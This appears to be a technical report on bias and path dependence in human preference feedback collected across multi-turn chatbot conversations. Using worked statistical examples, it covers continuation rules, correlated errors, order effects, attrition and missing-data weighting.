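# Bias and path dependence in preference feedback from multi-turn conversations

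## How preference feedback is collected in a conversation

Preference feedback is a record of which language model reply a person prefers. Developers use it to train chat assistants, and public websites use it to rank them. The simplest way to collect it is to show someone one question and two answers. But people mostly use these systems in conversations, so developers collect judgements there too. A person writes a message, reads two candidate replies, picks one and continues the conversation. The pick is recorded as a judgement and also shapes the rest of the conversation. Later judgements therefore depend on earlier choices, which is called path dependence. Some people stop partway through, so the number of judgements falls from turn to turn, which is called attrition.

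In this report, a turn is one message from the person together with the model's reply or candidate replies. The opening turn is the first one, before any model reply has influenced the conversation. The history is everything said before the replies being judged, including the person's latest message. A comparison is a recorded judgement that one candidate reply is better than another, given the same history.

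### From comparisons to a trained model

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a history and a reply and outputs a number that is higher for replies people are likely to prefer. Finally, the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely. In this last step the language model is called the policy, because it acts as a rule for choosing a reply given the history. A penalty keeps the policy close to its initial version, because the reward model only approximates people's judgments.

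Comparisons are choices and the reward model needs scores. The standard bridge is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(person prefers A to B, given history h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(h, A) − r(h, B))))

Here r(h, A) is the score of reply A after history h. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.73 that the person picks A. A difference of 3 would give 0.95, and equal scores give 0.5. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the person's choice. With scores of 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if they pick B.

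The predicted probability that one reply is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Scores of 102 and 101 give 0.73, as does any other pair that differs by 1. Adding a constant to the scores of all replies that share a conversation history changes no predictions, even if the constant differs between histories. So comparisons between these replies carry no direct information about whether one history is better to have reached than another.

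The formula also assumes that a stable score exists. Lambert objects in the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that preferences drift during labelling and depend on context and framing. This objection is stronger for conversations than for isolated questions, because the person judging has partly created the context.

Ranking models works the same way, except that each model gets a score, rather than each reply. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) fitted such scores to around 240,000 votes in which visitors to a public website compared two anonymous models.

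Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It scores a reply by dividing the reply's probability under the policy by its probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, taking the logarithm, and multiplying by a constant. These scores go into the Bradley-Terry formula, and training adjusts the policy directly to raise the scores of chosen replies relative to rejected ones. Lambert says DPO performs slightly worse than reinforcement learning, but that developers of leading models still use it widely because it is simple.

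In practice, developers combine these methods. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained a reward model on human comparisons, used it to pick the best of typically 10 to 30 sampled replies for further training, and then ran DPO. Meta did this in six rounds, with new comparisons in each.

### What changes after the opening turn

In a single-turn dataset, someone chooses the prompts before the models answer them. The selection may be poor, but it would be the same whichever models were compared.

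From the second turn on this no longer holds. Write m1 for the person's first message, a1 for the model reply that enters the conversation, and m2 for the person's next message. The chance of meeting a particular history at the second turn is then a product:

P(m1, a1, m2) = P(m1) × P(a1 enters the history, given m1) × P(m2, given m1 and a1)

A single-turn dataset involves only P(m1). In a multi-turn conversation, the chance that reply a1 enters the history depends on which models were on offer, the person's taste, and the continuation rule, which determines the reply or model the conversation continues with after a judgement. The chance of the next message, m2, depends on how the person reacts to a1. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of work on multi-turn interaction, makes the same distinction between static evaluation, where the histories are fixed in advance,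 and interactive settings, where the next message depends on the model's last reply.

A large share of the preference data that developers train on comes from multi-turn conversations. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta gathered over a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches and added more multi-turn samples to make the data more complex. For Llama 3, annotators compared replies at each turn of conversations that averaged 3.8 turns. If every turn yields one comparison, about three in four of those comparisons come after at least one earlier model reply. The average length ranged from 4.1 turns for general English to 1.6 for reasoning and tool use. Unpaid visitors to a website had shorter conversations, averaging 1.3 turns in the data that Chiang and colleagues had by January 2024.

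### Continuation rules

The continuation rule can change the course of a conversation, as an invented example shows. Ana's heating has been broken for a week, her landlord does not answer, and she asks what to do. Model P replies with a short, polite letter she could send. Model Q asks which country she lives in and lists common legal remedies for tenants. Ana prefers the letter. She then asks for a firmer version, then for a deadline in it, and at the fourth turn she asks what to do if the landlord ignores that as well. If she had preferred Q's reply, her second message would have named her country, and a letter might never have come up.

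When people judge each turn during the conversation, the most common rule is to continue with the chosen reply. Lambert calls this the traditional practice, where people give preferences on every response. If Ana chooses P's letter, it becomes part of the history, and both P and Q have to respond when she asks for a firmer one. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) describes a version for comparing two models. A crowdworker chats with what is nominally one partner, but both models write a candidate reply at every turn. The worker picks one and writes down why, and the pick becomes the partner's actual reply. If P wins the first turn and Q the second, both models write their third replies from a history that neither would have produced alone. That history may also contain errors. Lambert points out that a chosen reply is only better than the alternatives shown, and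 sometimes all of them are wrong, so the chosen reply's error stays in the conversation.

Under another rule, the model the person prefers at the opening turn gives all the later replies. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the PRISM dataset was collected this way. Participants first rated replies from up to four models, then continued with only the highest-rated model and rated two new samples from it at each later turn. Under this rule, Ana continues with P, and at the second turn she chooses between two firmer letters, both by P. Her later comparisons can show which of P's replies she likes better, but not how Q would have handled her follow-up. P also receives follow-up questions only from people who already liked it.

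The opposite approach is to draw new models at each turn. Models R and S receive a history containing P's letter and have to make it firmer, although neither of them wrote it. One reply must still enter the history each time, usually the chosen one, so this rule changes which models compete at a turn, but Ana's preferences still determine the topic. Drawing new models also adds variety. The Llama 3 developers used several models with different training recipes and sampled replies from two of them for each prompt.

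Parallel conversations avoid the patchwork because P and Q each talk to Ana separately and see only their own earlier replies. On Chatbot Arena, visitors who cannot decide after the first answers may keep chatting until they can choose, and then cast one vote. But if both models share one message box, Ana's request for a firmer letter also goes to Q, which never wrote a letter. Alternatively, people can send each model different messages. In PRISM-X, 530 people talked to four models in four panels for at least two minutes per topic, and decided how many turns to give each. Ana could then ask P for the firmer letter and tell Q her country. But the two second replies would answer different messages, so a preference between them would not be a comparison in the sense defined above. Kirk and colleagues dealt with this by recording a choice at the opening turn, before the conversations diverged,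 and asking for rankings of the four complete conversations at the end.

Those final rankings are whole-conversation judgements. Some designs collect only this kind of judgement. For example, Ana talks to P for four turns and to Q for four turns, then says which conversation was better. Visitors to the French government's comparison site can react to individual messages and also vote on the whole conversation. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) reports a leaderboard that combines both signals in one Bradley-Terry ranking. That makes more of the data usable, but it treats a reaction to one reply late in P's conversation and a verdict on the entire exchange as evidence of the same thing, when they may be evidence of different things.

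"Judging only at the end" can also mean judging only the last reply. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset, models generated new versions of the earlier assistant replies in existing conversations, and three to five annotators per sample compared two candidates for the final reply. The annotators' choices don't affect the conversation history, which removes one source of path dependence. However, the conversations are somewhat artificial. In the part of the data that comes from ShareGPT, a collection of real chats, users wrote their later messages in response to the original replies, but annotators saw the newly generated ones instead. In Ana's case, her request for a firmer letter would follow a reply that might not contain a letter.

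### One conversation, four training examples

Reward models and DPO both take a history, a chosen reply and a rejected reply. A conversation with a judgement at every turn therefore has to come apart into pieces of that form, and practitioners call this unrolling. If Ana chose a1 over b1, then a2 over b2 and so on, always continuing with her choice, her four turns become four examples:

| Example | History | Chosen | Rejected |
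|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | m1 | a1 | b1 |
| 2 | m1, a1, m2 | a2 | b2 |
| 3 | m1, a1, m2, a2, m3 | a3 | b3 |
| 4 | m1, a1, m2, a2, m3, a3, m4 | a4 | b4 |

In each row, the training procedure masks the history, so the model takes the history as input but the loss covers only the replies in the last two columns. If a1 led the conversation into a dead end that became visible at the fourth turn, training on example 4 does not lower the probability of a1, and training on example 1 raises it.

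Lambert describes unrolling as common practice and warns that it "needs to be done carefully to not bias the training data", but doesn't explain the bias. The table shows some of it, since the message m1 occurs in all four rows. The reply a1 occurs once as a winner and three times as context, while b1 occurs only once. People who stay for more turns also have more weight in the data. If Ana stays for four turns and somebody else leaves after one, four of the five examples come from Ana.

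The four rows also come from the same person, whose standards and tastes affect all of them. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) gives a rough idea of how strong such shared influences are. In 7,990 opening turns from PRISM, one person's ratings of two unrelated models on the same prompt had a correlation of 0.14, after adjusting for how well each model scored overall. Much of this would cancel in a comparison, since a generous rater scores both replies higher. A liking for short replies does not cancel, and it would bias all four of Ana's choices in the same direction. If the errors in her four comparisons had a correlation of 0.2 with one another, the variance of their average would be 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6 times that of four independent comparisons, so the four would be as informative as 2.5 independent ones.

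Statisticians have methods for handling that sort of clustering, and RLHF developers have already dealt with a similar case. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, labellers ranked four to nine replies per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Lambert recounts that the reward model overfitted when the developers shuffled these pairs into the data as if they were unrelated. They fixed the overfitting by keeping all pairs from one prompt in the same batch and averaging their loss. Grouping Ana's four examples in the same way would make her count once.

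Grouping does not remove a deeper dependence, which is that the label of example 1 determines part of the input of example 2. Ana's history contains a1 because she preferred it, so the data contain no example of what she would have chosen after b1. Deleting a doubtful label does not undo its influence either. The Llama 3 developers discarded comparisons in which the two replies were about equally good. If Ana had barely cared which of the two firmer letters she got, that policy would remove example 2, but the letter she picked would remain in the histories of examples 3 and 4.

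It might be better for someone other than Ana to judge the replies, because a person who judges replies to their own messages may reward flattery and agreement. Lambert mentions this as an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman. But a conversation has to continue in real time, so collecting judgements turn by turn is impractical unless the person writing the messages can also choose between the replies. For now, the same person usually does both.

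### Three separate problems

Data like Ana's can go wrong in three ways that are easy to confuse. One is that early choices determine which conversation histories get judged. Ana liked a letter at the opening turn, so her later comparisons are all about letters to landlords. A reward model trained on data from people like her will have few training examples of conversations that began with the legal remedies, so its scores for those conversations will be unreliable.

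Later turns are also judged only by the users who remain. Some users may leave because both opening replies were useless, and others because they got a good answer. Neither group contributes feedback at the fourth turn, and the users who do may differ from them in patience or in the kind of problem they brought. This would happen even if a coin toss, rather than the user's preference, decided which reply entered the history.

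The third question is whether the best next reply makes the best conversation. Li and colleagues define a conversation's value as a sum over all its turns, so a reply matters partly for the later turns it leads to. Q's question about the country was less satisfying to read than a finished letter, but it might have got Ana a working radiator sooner. Even if a developer sampled every history evenly and paid every participant to stay to the end, the per-turn comparisons would still favour the letter.

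## How an early choice shapes later comparisons

How far an early choice like Ana's distorts the data depends on how conversation histories come about.

### The distribution of histories

The earlier formula for the second turn extends to any later one. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, model a conversation as alternating replies and messages, to which preference collection adds a choice between candidate replies. The chance of reaching a history h_t at turn t is then

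P(h_t) = P(m1) × product over k = 1 … t−1 of [ M(c_k | h_k) × C(a_k | h_k, c_k) × T(m_(k+1) | h_k, a_k) ]

Here c_k is the set of candidates at turn k, and a_k is the one that enters the history. M is the probability that the models generate those candidates, C is the probability that a_k enters the history, and T is the probability of the person's next message. The formula gives the joint probability of a history and the candidates that did not enter it. Summing over those candidates gives the probability of the history alone.

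The continuation rule determines C. If the conversation continues with the chosen reply, C is the chance that the person prefers that reply. If a coin toss decides between two candidates, C is one half, and the person's taste affects the history only through their messages. If the conversation continues with the model rated highest at the opening turn (the locked-in model), M changes too, because only that model writes candidates from then on.

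Mild preferences compound over a conversation because people choose a reply at every turn, and the probabilities of those choices multiply. Suppose every turn offers one agreeable reply and one blunt one, and people pick the agreeable one 70% of the time. Of 1,000 conversations that reach the fourth turn, 343 would contain three agreeable replies and 27 would contain three blunt ones. If people were equally likely to pick either reply, there would be 125 of each.

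The data is hard to repair afterwards. Zhao and Jiang (2026) describe this problem in *Verifiable Self-Evolution for Open-Ended Dialogue Skills via Future-Feedback Prediction*, where they tried to improve a sales assistant from its logs. When they changed a reply, the customer's recorded reaction was still a reaction to the original. Similarly, we can't swap Q's reply into Ana's conversation and keep her second message, because she was responding to a different reply.

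### What stays valid

When Ana prefers one firmer letter to another, her choice is valid evidence of what she prefers given that conversation history. Her earlier choices determined which letters she compared, but they don't make her answer wrong. Averages across people can mislead, however, because some people are more likely than others to reach a given history.

Suppose half of all people pick the shorter of two replies 80% of the time and the other half pick it 30% of the time, at every turn and regardless of earlier turns. Short replies then win 55% of comparisons overall. But 73% of the people who picked the short reply at the first turn belong to the half that usually prefers short replies, so short replies win 66% of second-turn comparisons among those who picked short first. Among people who picked the long reply first, short replies win 41%. A reward model trained on these comparisons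 would learn to score a short reply higher when it follows another short reply, although nobody's preference depends on the history.

In the collected data, a short earlier reply is a good predictor that the person prefers short replies, because the person chose it. In ordinary use, the person didn't choose the earlier reply, so its length isn't evidence of their taste. A reward model that learned this pattern would then favour short replies for people who never asked for them.

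So an average over later turns describes the particular mix of people and conversation histories that the continuation rule produced. It applies to all users only if people hardly differ, or if something other than their preferences determined which history each person reached.

### Two models and a thousand people

An extreme example illustrates the effect on model scores. Model A suits 600 of 1,000 people, and model B suits the other 400. Everyone gives the model that suits them 80 points out of 100 and the other model 40. If everyone rated both models, A would average 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 40 = 64 and B would average 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 40 = 56.

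Now suppose everyone rates both models at the opening turn and continues with the one they rated higher. From the second turn on, each model gets ratings only from the people it suits, 600 for A and 400 for B.

| | Model A | Model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean if everyone rates both | 64 | 56 | 8 |
| Mean after lock-in | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Inflation | 16 | 24 | |

Both mean scores are too high, and the gap between them has vanished. Each mean is inflated by the share of people who left the model times how much lower they would rate it than those who stayed, which is 0.4 × 40 = 16 points for A and 0.6 × 40 = 24 for B. The less popular model therefore gains more, and it can even overtake the other. If the 400 people B suits gave it 85 instead of 80, its true mean would be 58, which is 6 points below A's, but after lock-in it would lead by 5.

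Careless choices weaken the effect. If one person in ten continues with the wrong model by mistake, the later means are 77.2 for A and 74.3 for B, so about 3 points of the original 8-point gap return. If everyone chose at random, the later means would be 64 and 56 again. The better people are at finding the model that suits them, the harder it is to tell from the later scores which model is better overall.

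That information is still available in the opening turn, where everyone rated both models and 600 people chose A. It is a mistake to treat the later scores as a second, independent measurement of the same thing.

The size of the effect depends on the strong assumptions that people's tastes differ a lot and stay the same from turn to turn, and that a given score means the same thing from each person. The example also assumes that nobody stops early. If all 1,000 people preferred A, A's later scores would be unbiased and B would have no later scores.

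### Recovery after a bad reply

People avoid bad replies, so few conversation histories contain one. Suppose a model makes a serious error in 20% of its replies. A collection interface shows two replies with independent errors, and when only one of them is wrong, people pick the good one 90% of the time. An error then enters the history in 7.2% of turns. In ordinary use, the model gives only one reply, so an error enters the history in 20% of turns.

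The few conversations that contain an error are also unusual. In slightly more than half of them, both candidate replies were wrong, often because the question was hard. In the rest, the person preferred the faulty reply, probably because they didn't notice the error, and so wouldn't ask the model to fix it. The data therefore contains few good examples for training a model to recover when a user objects.

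Gao and colleagues prove a guarantee for their own training method that shows why such gaps matter. Their bound on how far the trained model can fall behind a target policy grows with the square root of the ratio between how often the target policy reaches a history and how often the training conversations do. If the training conversations never contain an error, that ratio is infinite for any target policy that sometimes makes one, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

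Because of the same mechanism, the data miss replies that start badly but would have ended well. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect, after a cat that burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids all stoves, even cold ones. Denrell (2024) explains in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that people retry the options they overrate and discover their mistake, but avoid the options they underrate. The letter was chosen over Q's question, so no conversation in the data can show whether the question would have served Ana better.

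This consequence requires only the weak assumption that people usually prefer the better reply. How much it matters depends on how often the trained model will make its own errors.

### Two replies from one model

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) note in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* that pairs of replies from a locked-in model were more similar in style and content than the opening replies, and received closer scores.

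To see why, suppose a reply's score is the sum of a part that belongs to the model and a part that varies from one sample to the next, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. The difference between replies from two models then has a standard deviation of 20, while the difference between two replies from one model has a standard deviation of 14, because the model's part cancels. The effect of anything the model always does cancels too, so if P is polite in every letter, comparing its letters can't show how much Ana values politeness.

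Slight preferences are also less reliable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), annotators judged 75 pairs of replies a second time. They preferred the same reply in 74% of cases where they had first called it much better, but in only 59% where they had called it slightly better. The researchers then dropped the slight preferences from their tests of models.

Errors on close pairs can substantially distort what a reward model learns. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reversed 30% of the labels in the data used to train reward models. When the reversed pairs had the smallest margins, 40% of one model's preferences flipped, compared with 23% when they had the largest margins. However, Wu reversed every label in the affected group, while real annotators get only some of the close pairs wrong.

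Narrower differences are likely but not inevitable, because a developer can sample one model under different instructions and get replies that differ as much as replies from two different models.

### Luck and ties at the opening turn

Every rating depends partly on chance. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched PRISM for people who had rated almost the same exchange more than once. In an extreme case, one participant gave an identical greeting 10, 50 and 100 points. Across 683 near-identical pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136, which was about one standard deviation of the shifts in a person's scores.

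If the shifts follow a normal distribution and a typical shift is 15 points, a person who would on average rate one model 8 points above another will rate the other one higher about 30% of the time. With the 40-point difference in the worked example, this happens less than 1% of the time. Luck therefore matters mainly when a person has no strong preference between the models.

PRISM broke exact ties for the top score by picking one of the tied models at random, and the participant continued with that model for the rest of the conversation. Among participants who gave two models the same top score, chance alone decided who continued with which, so their later scores allow a fair comparison of the two models for that group.

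Luck also produces a misleading drop in the top-rated model's rating. If four equally good models each get a rating with a random error of 10 points (one standard deviation), the highest rating will be about 10 points too high on average. That model's next rating will then be about 10 points lower on average, even though its replies are as good as before.

Options that lose early are never rated again, so an unlucky low rating is never corrected. In *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) prove that if options with better results so far are more likely to get further trials, every option's average tends to fall below its true mean. A lucky start leads to more trials, which pull the average back down, while an unlucky start leaves few trials to pull it back up. Denrell shows that some bias remains even if a bad start leads to fewer trials rather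 than none. In one example, a learner takes two draws from a distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then ten more if their average is positive and only one more if it isn't. The final average is −0.14 in expectation and negative in 59% of cases.

The rule for breaking ties can also affect the comparison. In a small case that Nie and colleagues work out, two options get one trial each, whichever does better gets a third trial, and ties go to the first option. If both succeed 80% of the time, their formulas give an expected average of 73.6% for the first option and 78.4% for the second. The options are equally good, but the one the tie rule favours looks almost 5 points worse on average.

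This bias runs in the opposite direction to the inflation in the two-model example, and which one appears depends on how the analyst averages the ratings. Suppose everyone in that example gives three more ratings after the opening turn. Averaging each person's ratings of a model and then averaging over people gives the correct values, 64 and 56, because someone who rated A once counts as much as someone who rated it four times. But luck biases this kind of average downward. Pooling all the ratings removes the effect of luck when there are many people, since each further rating is right on average, but the inflation returns, with 74.3 for A and 69.1 for B. Using only the opening ratings avoids both problems.

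When the conversation keeps the chosen reply but doesn't commit to the model that wrote it, the effect of an early accident might fade or grow. It grows if replies that resemble the history have an advantage in the next comparison. The standard toy model of this growth is an urn with one red and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats. The share of red balls eventually settles, but it can settle anywhere between 0 and 1, and the first few draws have the most influence on where.

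A similar effect occurs between people. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006), 14,341 participants could download unknown songs, and some of them could see what earlier participants had chosen. Stronger social influence made the songs' success more unequal and unpredictable, although the best songs rarely did poorly. In a single conversation, Ana has no other people's choices to follow. Her choices would behave like the urn only if one letter made the next more attractive to her, and she might just as well get tired of letters. This consequence needs a stronger assumption than any other in this section.

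### Correlated errors within a conversation

How much information correlated errors cost follows from a short calculation. Suppose a conversation yields n comparisons whose errors all have variance s² and whose correlation is ρ for every pair. The variance of their sum is

n × s² + n × (n − 1) × ρ × s²

With independent errors it would be n × s². The ratio of the two is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (n − 1) × ρ

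Dividing the number of comparisons by the design effect gives the number of independent comparisons that would be equally informative. This is how Ana's four comparisons came to count as 2.5 independent ones.

Real conversations differ in length, so using the mean length for n understates the design effect. The right value is the sum of the squared lengths divided by the sum of the lengths, which gives long conversations more weight. Suppose half of 2,000 conversations have one comparison and half have seven, with a correlation of 0.2. The mean length is 4, which gives a design effect of 1.6. The weighted length is (1 + 49) / (1 + 7) = 6.25, which gives the correct design effect of 2.05, so the 8,000 comparisons are worth about 3,900 independent ones. If a model wins 51.3% of them, an analyst who ignores the clustering will find the result 2.3 standard errors above 50% and call it significant.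 With the correction, it is 1.6 standard errors above 50%, which most people would not call significant.

When Kirk and colleagues analysed who raises which topics in PRISM, they clustered standard errors by participant, which also allows for correlation between different conversations by the same person. The simple formula assumes the same correlation for all pairs of turns, but neighbouring turns are probably more correlated than distant ones. Any value of ρ is also a guess until someone estimates it from the data. The correction only widens the error bars and doesn't change which histories are in the data.

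### Order effects within one person

Judging one item can change how someone judges the next. The cases so far left this out by assuming that people's tastes were fixed and only the material changed. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) tested for this effect in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* by predicting each score from a reference score for the item and the score the same worker had given just before. If order didn't matter, including the previous score wouldn't improve the prediction.

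Workers' previous answers affected their next ones, but not always in the same direction. When workers rated translations, each extra point on one score raised the next by 0.03 points among careful workers and 0.19 among workers who had failed the quality checks. One explanation is anchoring, where people start from their last score and adjust. When workers gave yes-or-no answers about pairs of sentences, a yes made another yes less likely. This could be because they contrasted each pair with the previous one, or because of the gambler's fallacy, the feeling that a no is due after a yes.

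Preferences also show both patterns. In an experiment by Chang, Kim and Cho (*Sequential effects in preference decision*, 2017), 16 students rated the same neutral photograph about 0.14 standard deviations higher after an attractive photograph than after an unattractive one. *Sequential biases on subjective judgments*, a study of ratings of faces and ringtones, separates two simultaneous effects. Ratings moved towards the previous rating, by 0.21 units for each unit for faces, and away from the quality of the previous item. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one annotator reported giving lower subjectivity scores after a run of very subjective texts, which would be contrast.

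The order in which people answer questions or rate items can also affect their judgments. In an experiment reported in *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), annotators labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when they were asked about hate speech before offensive language, and 39.3% when they were asked about it after. For *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022), 240 workers rated five items in every possible order. Early scores were close together, and later ones separated good items from bad ones more clearly, perhaps because people avoid extreme scores until they know the range. If people rate opening replies just as cautiously, the scores that determine which model is locked in will be close together, and the choice will depend on luck more often.

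Mathur and colleagues recommend giving every worker the items in a different random order, so that order effects cancel out when the scores are averaged. In their data, a translation scored 0.18 standard deviations lower after a poor translation than after a good one. Averaging over 15 workers reduced the difference only to 0.12, because all of them had seen the same order. Randomising the order is impossible in a conversation, since Ana, for example, can't judge the firmer letter before the first one exists.

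When a rater compares two candidate replies, the effects of general generosity, a good mood or a high anchor largely cancel out. An order effect biases the comparison only if it helps one candidate more than the other, for example by favoring the one that sounds more like the reply the rater chose before. The studies above measured single ratings or labels, so their effect sizes do not apply directly to comparisons.

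There is some reason to suspect such an effect. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often construct a preference while answering, especially on questions of value. One participant rated the same neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 once and 54 another time. In Wu's experiment, 50 people chose between two replies and then explained their choice on a page that sometimes showed the reply they had rejected instead. They failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and many justified a choice they hadn't made. Wu did not test later comparisons, but cites earlier work with pictures of faces in which such false choices carried over into people's later choices. If believing that you chose something makes you like it more, choosing a letter could make Ana fonder of letters, as the urn model requires.

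Other evidence suggests that people's judgements can be quite steady. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked which contrastive phrases in research papers annoyed them, with 80 hidden repeats. One annotator kept the same label on 61 of the repeats and the other on 67. The changes into and out of "annoying" were few and roughly balanced, and neither annotator drifted much within a batch, though one marked more phrases as annoying in a second batch, labelled on a different day. Because the phrases were unrelated and shown in random order, the study is better evidence about drift over time than about the influence of an annotator's own earlier choices. Ghafouri and colleagues also expect judgements to be stable when one reply is clearly better. Order effects are therefore most likely to change the outcome of a comparison when the candidates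 are close, as two replies from a locked-in model usually are.

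## What is lost when people stop

Most people stop early, though the two-model example assumed that nobody does. When they stop, the feedback doesn't include what they would have thought of the next reply.

### How long conversations last

Public chat logs give the best idea of how quickly people leave. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave free access to ChatGPT to anyone who agreed to the release of their chats, and collected about a million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024. Only 41% of the conversations went beyond one turn, and 3.7% beyond ten. The mean was 2.5 turns.

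These figures imply that the 59% of conversations that ended after one turn contain only 23% of all turns, while the others average 4.7 turns each. People were also much more likely to continue after a later turn (73%) than after the opening turn (41%).

Conversations in other logs differ in average length, but the distributions have a similar shape. Zhao and colleagues give a mean of 2.0 turns for LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million conversations from the website behind Chatbot Arena. *ShareChat* (2025) covers 142,808 conversations from five chat products, with a mean of 4.6 turns and a median of 2, compared with a median of 1 for both WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Users had published the ShareChat conversations themselves, and people probably share long exchanges more often than short ones. The logs also seem to be a fair guide to conversations held to compare models. *Search Arena* (2025) reports that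 its 24,000 conversations with search-based models have a similar distribution of turns to a later WildChat release of 4.8 million conversations.

Conversation length also depends on the product. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) counts the pairs of a model reply and the user's response to it in each ShareChat conversation. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all have a median of 3 pairs, but their means are 7.5, 11.2 and 6.2 because a few conversations are very long. The shorter half of the Gemini conversations can contain at most 13% of the Gemini pairs. Perplexity, which people mostly use for search, has a median of 1 and a mean of 1.6.

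A log shows that a conversation ended, but not why, and it may not show whether the person left. Zhao and colleagues pieced conversations together by matching the earlier messages in each request, so if someone got stuck and started again in a new window, the restart would count as a separate conversation and the first would look abandoned.

### Who stays

Suppose half of 1,000 people would give a model 80 points at every turn and the other half would give it 40, so the true mean is 60. After each turn, the satisfied people continue with probability 0.8 and the others with probability 0.4.

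| Turn | Satisfied people | Others | Mean score | Share who continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 60 | 60% |
| 2 | 400 | 200 | 66.7 | 67% |
| 3 | 320 | 80 | 72 | 72% |
| 4 | 256 | 32 | 75.6 | 76% |

The mean is 6.7 points too high at the second turn and 15.6 too high at the fourth, though nobody changed their mind and the model did not improve. Each person's chance of continuing stays the same, but the last column still rises because the people who tend to leave have already left. So the jump from 41% to 73% in WildChat may only reflect that some people had a single question, and it doesn't show that people become more engaged as they chat.

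People also leave because they are satisfied, as Ana might after copying the letter into an email. If the satisfied people continue with probability 0.4 and the others with 0.8, the mean falls to 53.3 at the second turn and 44.4 at the fourth. When ratings fall during a conversation, the model may be getting worse at long conversations, or the people it helped may be leaving first. Continued chatting is an equally ambiguous sign of quality, although some developers use it as a reward in training.

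Attrition can also change which kind of reply wins most comparisons. In the earlier example, half of all people picked the shorter reply 80% of the time and the other half picked it 30% of the time, so short replies won 55% of comparisons. If people who like short replies get what they need quickly and continue with probability 0.4, while the others continue with probability 0.8, short replies win only 46.7% of comparisons at the second turn. A reward model trained on those comparisons would learn to score long replies higher in the middle of a conversation.

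### Three kinds of missing data

Whether an analyst can correct for this depends on why people left. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when analysts can safely ignore the process that made data missing. Statisticians now distinguish three cases. Let R be 1 if someone gives a rating at some turn and 0 if they have left, let Y be the rating they give or would have given, and let X be everything recorded about them up to that point.

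- Missing completely at random: P(R = 1 | X, Y) is the same for everyone. A server fault that cuts off one conversation in ten, whatever its content, is an example. The remaining ratings are fewer but still representative.
- Missing at random: P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1 | X). Departures depend only on things on record. People who gave the opening reply a low rating might leave more often, but among people who gave it the same rating, those who leave would have rated the next reply just like those who stay.
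- Missing not at random: P(R = 1 | X, Y) still depends on Y after taking X into account. Two people give the opening reply 70 points, but one of them then notices that the legal advice is wrong and leaves without a word.

The name "missing at random" is misleading, since such data can be missing for very systematic reasons. Statisticians have also used the terms inconsistently. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, a textbook chapter, credits all three categories to Rubin, but *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (2013) points out that Rubin's paper never mentions MCAR. It also shows that later authors often cited Rubin for a stronger condition, which covers every pattern of missing data that could have occurred, while Rubin's covers only the pattern that did.

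Whether data are missing at random depends on what the designer recorded as well as on how people behave. If Ana leaves because she has her letter, the data lost when she leaves may be missing at random, provided the website had asked whether her problem was solved. Otherwise, they are missing not at random.

If Ana has no further question, she has no next reply to rate, and "the rating she would have given" refers to a conversation she had no reason to have. Estimating the average for all 1,000 people makes sense when comparing the second turn with the first. But a developer who wants to predict how people will judge replies in later turns may care only about those who get that far. For that purpose, attrition does no harm as long as the same kinds of people leave during collection as in ordinary use. Paid annotators who have to finish a set number of turns don't meet that condition.

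### Weighting the people who remain

If departures depend only on things on record, each person who stayed can stand in for similar people who left. This is inverse-probability weighting. Horvitz and Thompson proposed the idea for surveys in 1952, and Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao developed it for regression with missing data in the 1990s. The estimate is

weighted mean = Σ (Y_i / p_i) / Σ (1 / p_i)

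where the sums run over the people who stayed, and p_i is the probability that someone with the same record as person i stays.

Suppose the opening ratings in the worked example are on record. The analyst can then see that 400 of the 500 people who gave 80 points stayed, as did 200 of the 500 who gave 40. Those who stayed get weights of 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 and 1 / 0.4 = 2.5, respectively. Each group then counts as 500 people, and the mean is 60 again.

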